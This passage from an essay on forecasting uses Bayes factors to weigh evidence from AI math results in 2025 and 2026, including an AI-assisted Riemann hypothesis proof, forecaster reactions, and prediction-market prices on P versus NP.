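A calculation with invented numbers shows how this limits the evidence. Suppose that in July 2025 Nora is comparing two views: AI has gained an ability for creative mathematics, or it has only become more reliable at what it could already do. If AI had an 80% chance of solving five problems this easy under the first view and a 60% chance under the second, the Bayes factor is 1.3 and her odds barely change. If AI had instead solved a hard problem that needed an original idea, with a 50% chance under the first view and 5% under the second, the factor would have been 10.

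The medals were better evidence about reliability. Each model could submit only one answer per problem, and none of the five proofs had a logical gap. A system that solves such problems 70% of the time has a 17% chance of solving all five, while one that solves them 90% of the time has a 59% chance, so the result is 3.5 times as likely with the more reliable system. Epoch AI thinks this could matter outside mathematics, in fields where experts can recognise good work but computers can't check it.

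Even so, the Forecasting Research Institute is right to count the 2022 forecasts among the AI forecasts in which superforecasters and experts were both too pessimistic, since the forecasters had to predict the three years of progress that led to the medals. But most of the news of that progress had arrived before July 2025. In a copy made shortly before the contest, the list of related forecasts on Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) put the first gold medal for a publicly available language model at about January 10, 2026. The winning models weren't public, so we can't score that date against their results, but these forecasters evidently thought gold was months away.

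A forecaster who had kept up with the crowd therefore had little to revise in July. One who still held her 2022 view had to revise a lot because she had missed three years of news. If she treated the medals as a sudden jump, she would expect the next advance to be just as sudden.

She would also have been wrong to raise her forecasts for coding. AI Digest's readers forecast too high a score on SWE-bench Verified for the end of that year. Epoch AI lists three arguments for their forecast: coding tasks suit reasoning models, laboratories train specifically for this benchmark, and scores usually climb quickly once they pass the middle of the scale. Epoch AI found these arguments broadly right and was puzzled that the score still fell short.

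### How far away the Riemann proof looked

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the prime numbers stay close to a smooth average pattern. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day.

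Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the crowd forecast on Metaculus from just before the announcement. It centred on 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s. The mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before the proof, according to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*

Mowshowitz allows one partial excuse, which is that many people who forecast on Metaculus don't update their forecasts. The crowd's real view was therefore probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though still far from 2026. The median can also rest on very few people. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when an AI working alone will settle a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median was August 2035 with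 18 forecasters and December 2035 with 17. If most people in such a small group never update their forecasts, the median can hardly move, whatever happens in mathematics.

More active forecasters were less surprised. On isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020), another Metaculus question, 230 forecasters gave AI a 38% chance in late 2025. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. That figure covered all five problems still open after AI solved the one on fluid flow in September. Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten, so a superforecaster who said 10% has much less reason to change her methods than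 someone who expected to wait until the 2040s.

The most confident forecast came from an AI, Claude. In an exchange Mowshowitz shows, it gave a proof within 40 days a probability of 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. If the chance of a proof were the same every day, 0.05% per 40 days would put the median about 150 years away. The crowd's median of 2035 would imply about 0.8% per 40 days, which is above Claude's ceiling. People who expect AI to keep improving would put less probability on the next few weeks, so 0.8% is only a rough guide, but Claude could have used it to see that its ceiling was too low. In a later review of its errors, Claude said the biggest was ignoring why anyone would ask. A question about a proof in the next 40 days is some evidence that one may already exist.

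### Rules that made the forecasts look later

Some forecasters give distant dates for Millennium problems more because of the prize's rules than because they doubt AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem. The question counted a problem as solved only when the Clay institute recognized the solution, which it does at least two years after publication. For the Poincaré conjecture, the only one people had already solved, recognition took seven years.

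Mayland therefore gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2% will almost certainly score well, although AI solved two Millennium problems in 2026. The panel's median expert and median superforecaster both gave about 20% for 2030, and in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* the median expert gave 60% for 2040. A reader can't tell how much of the 20% reflected views about mathematics rather than paperwork.

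Mayland gave much weight to a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the fluid-flow result in September 2026, about 20 months after he spoke. A rival company solved the problem, but his estimate of the timing was close. Mayland thought the other panelists had underused the remark, perhaps because some had never seen it.

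He also did a pre-mortem, imagining that a forecast had failed and working out why. He concluded that he was more likely to be underestimating progress than overestimating it. That was a reason to raise his estimates at once, unless an overestimate would have been the larger error.

### Whether the trend gave it away

By November there was a clear trend in AI mathematics, although no one could have predicted the month of the Riemann proof from it. Williams dates the trend's start to May 20, 2026, when an OpenAI model settled a fairly well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. The fluid-flow proof came in September. On October 6 OpenAI released more than 700 results, including one on a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

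The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the weaker version already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have. At a dinner on November 19, the evening before the full proof was announced, someone asked him whether one was still several years off, and he answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

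Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind the proof starts with an OpenAI announcement on October 6 and ends with the finished argument on November 16, less than six weeks later. A forecaster who reviewed her estimate once a quarter could have missed the whole sequence. Anyone who checked in October had reason to move their expected date for a proof from the 2040s to a few years away, and perhaps to put the chance of a proof within twelve months at 10% or 20%. With that forecast, they would have found the November proof moderately surprising.

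Some people did predict the proof. A commenter under Aaronson's post said he had bet on a proof by the end of 2027 and repeatedly argued for that prediction on the blog. One bold success is weak evidence of skill because readers don't see the bold forecasts that failed. A bold success was also weak evidence of skill for the extremist forecaster in the simulation by Lerch and colleagues.

### The argument that the problem was easier than expected

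When a hard problem is solved earlier than expected, either the solver was more capable than people thought or the problem was easier. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, describes a post that offered the second explanation after the Riemann proof. According to the post, the hypothesis may have been easier to prove than everyone believed, in which case there is no need to reassess AI's abilities in general.

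There is some truth to this. In May, *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery* (Howlett, 2026) described the hypothesis as so intimidating that hardly anyone worked on it. Decades without a solution are weaker evidence of difficulty if few people were trying. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had also written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI and shared it with colleagues months earlier. He says it has problems and is far from ready. If it eventually works, the hypothesis was within reach of one determined person in 2026. Alpöge also steered Claude to the right starting point before the model, in his words, "far outpaced" him.

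Nate Soares, a well-known advocate of AI safety, agreed, but replied that if the Riemann hypothesis was easier than expected, finding far more efficient ways to build AI may be too. He treats misjudged difficulty as a shared error, much like the single multiplier that may lie behind all of Nora's error bars. People judge difficulty from human experience, and if that misled them about the Riemann hypothesis, it may also mislead them about AI research.

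But people can misjudge how hard a task is for a machine in either direction. Mayland mentions Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Wiblin noted that AI systems had lost money running a café and a shop, so people had underestimated how hard those jobs were for a machine. A forecaster who learns that her sense of difficulty is unreliable should widen the range of dates in her forecast for AI research, but she needs another reason to move the forecast earlier.

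Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades, argues that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including making better AI. He also responds to the suspicion that laboratories had been solving whichever famous problems suited their systems by pointing out that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, for about thirty years, as the warning sign to watch for. Häggström adds that AI also made large gains over the past year in software engineering and computer security, and that these two fields and mathematics all have much in common with AI research.

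Naming a test in advance makes the evidence stronger, since nobody chose it for being easy. Aaronson made a related complaint after the fluid-flow proof, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). He recalls that even sceptical computer scientists used to say that AI solving Millennium problems would be the time to panic, and he objects to people who now demand some other sign. These people resemble Tetlock's experts, who committed to a revision beforehand and then made only part of it. But in both cases the old commitments were quick guesses, and few of the computer scientists had pictured an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still fail at running a shop.

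Williams writes that the intelligence needed for the proof may not extend far beyond abstract domains such as mathematics and coding, and that AI could solve the hardest problems while struggling to plan a wedding. But he also grants that proving theorems looks similar to the optimization work that improves AI models, so the result may foreshadow faster progress in that work.

Yudkowsky and Williams disagree less than they seem to, because both tie the gains to work that someone can check. Lean lets an AI check at once whether a step is valid. AI research includes a lot of easily checked work, such as making a program run faster, but also a lot that is hard to check, such as deciding which expensive experiment to run. The Redwood researcher drew that distinction earlier in 2026, raising the forecast for easily checked programming far more than the forecast for AI research after strong results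 on the programming tasks. Money also matters, since Aaronson puts the computing cost of the fluid-flow proof at $15 million or more, and few tasks attract that much.

### How two forecasters can agree on the surprise and differ on the lesson

Suppose Nora and a colleague start with the same three views about AI in autumn 2026. They also agree on how likely it is, under each view, that AI will be able to do all AI research by 2030. They differ only on how likely a Riemann proof in 2026 was under each view. The numbers are invented.

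| View of AI | Starting belief | AI research automated by 2030 | Chance of proof (Nora) | Belief after (Nora) | Chance of proof (colleague) | Belief after (colleague) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving quickly at research of all kinds | 20% | 50% | 20% | 38% | 30% | 60% |
| Improving quickly only where answers are checkable | 50% | 25% | 10% | 48% | 5% | 25% |
| No better than assumed, so a proof needs an easy problem | 30% | 15% | 5% | 14% | 5% | 15% |

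Before November, Nora and her colleague both give automated AI research by 2030 a 27% chance. They find the proof equally surprising, having each given it about a 10% chance. Afterwards, Nora moves to 33% and her colleague to 39%. If Nora had thought the proof ten times less likely under every view, she would have given it about a 1% chance and still ended at 33%.

If Soares is right, and learning that the Riemann hypothesis was easy should raise the 15% in the table's last row to 25%, Nora's forecast rises by only about one more point, because she gives little weight to the view that the problem was easy. The forecast of someone who explains the whole result that way rises by ten points, so the reply matters most to the people it was aimed at.

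Real forecasters have split along similar lines. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 13, 2026) that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. He gave AI's speed in mathematics as a major reason, and because he published a week before the Riemann proof, he was responding to the earlier trend. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. But he also gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself past every human expert before 2029, so his forecast doesn't rule out Patel's view.

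### The market on P versus NP

The quickest reaction came from people betting on P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answer it can quickly check. It is another Millennium problem, and after November 20 Aaronson called it the last great target. Mowshowitz quotes Patrick McKenzie, a writer on finance, who reported that real-money markets put the chance of a resolution before 2028 above 50%, up from 5% the week before.

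A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 50% is even odds, so the traders acted as if the week's news had a Bayes factor of at least 19. Evidence that strong is rare. Because no probability exceeds 1, a Bayes factor that large requires the news to have had less than about a 5% chance of occurring if P versus NP stays open until 2028.

The Riemann proof was only part of that news. On November 23 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own about four hours later. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP that dates from the late 1970s. It concerns computations made of additions and multiplications instead of logical steps, and the proofs show that no efficient sequence of these operations can compute certain polynomials. On November 24 OpenAI released a result on how fast a computer can multiply large grids of numbers.

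Researchers disagreed about how much the VP≠VNP proofs help with P versus NP. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge thought the proofs went far beyond earlier techniques and gave mathematicians a powerful tool whose range they still have to explore. Varun Kanade of Oxford said that P versus NP still needs new methods.

The Riemann result is evidence of AI's strength in mathematics generally but tells us nothing about computational complexity. The VP ≠ VNP result bears directly on the neighbouring problem, but it came from the same wave of models, so some of the evidence it gave about AI was already available on November 20. If each proof had multiplied the odds by the same factor, that factor would be 4.4, and the price on November 22 would have been about 19%. A much lower price that day would mean the traders were reacting mostly to the complexity result,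 and a higher one would mean they were reacting mostly to Riemann.

A rough estimate suggests that a factor of 19 is too large. If P versus NP stays open, the Riemann proof might have a 10% chance, which is about what the superforecasters gave for any Millennium problem being solved, and VP ≠ VNP might then have a 30% chance of being proved within days. The chance of both is 3%. A factor of 19 would require a 57% chance of both results by late November if P versus NP is solved before 2028. That seems high, since AI could have solved P versus NP in many ways and at many different times.

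Mowshowitz calls the jump an overreaction, but he partly blames the starting price, which he thinks should already have been above 5%. If the price had started at 15%, a move to 50% would need a factor of only 5.7, and the 57% would fall to a more believable 17%. Other forecasters had been equally cautious, however. An earlier price on Manifold's play-money market *Will AI resolve P vs NP by 2050?* was 45%. Spread evenly over the years to 2050, that is between 2% and 3% a year, so 5% before 2028 would not have looked odd by comparison.

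Traders gave a 16% chance that someone would resolve the problem, with verification, in the 37 days left of 2026. He thinks this is possible but the price is too high, and that the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 are too low. He has no firm view on the new price for 2028.

The prices are hard to reconcile with one another. If a 16% chance per 37 days continued, the chance of a resolution before 2028 would be about 85%. Traders at 50% must therefore think a resolution is unusually likely in the next few weeks, perhaps because they suspect that a laboratory already has a proof, a possibility Claude overlooked for Riemann. The prices for later dates seem too low. Going from 16% to 50% during 2027 means a 40% chance in that year if the problem is still open at its start. The same rate would give 70% before 2029 and 82% before 2030. Some discount is reasonable because a contract for 2035 ties up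 a trader's money for years, but a trader who believes the 2028 price has little reason to doubt a resolution by the later dates.

The market will also provide a small test of overreaction. Kwon and Tang found that share prices tend to fall back after news from categories with extreme outliers, and proofs of famous conjectures are surely such a category. If December passes without a proof, the price for 2028 should drop from 50% to about 40% even if the traders were right, because the 16% chance they gave to a proof in 2026 will be gone. Only a fall well below 40% without discouraging news would suggest that they overreacted in November, and that would be evidence from just one market and one episode.
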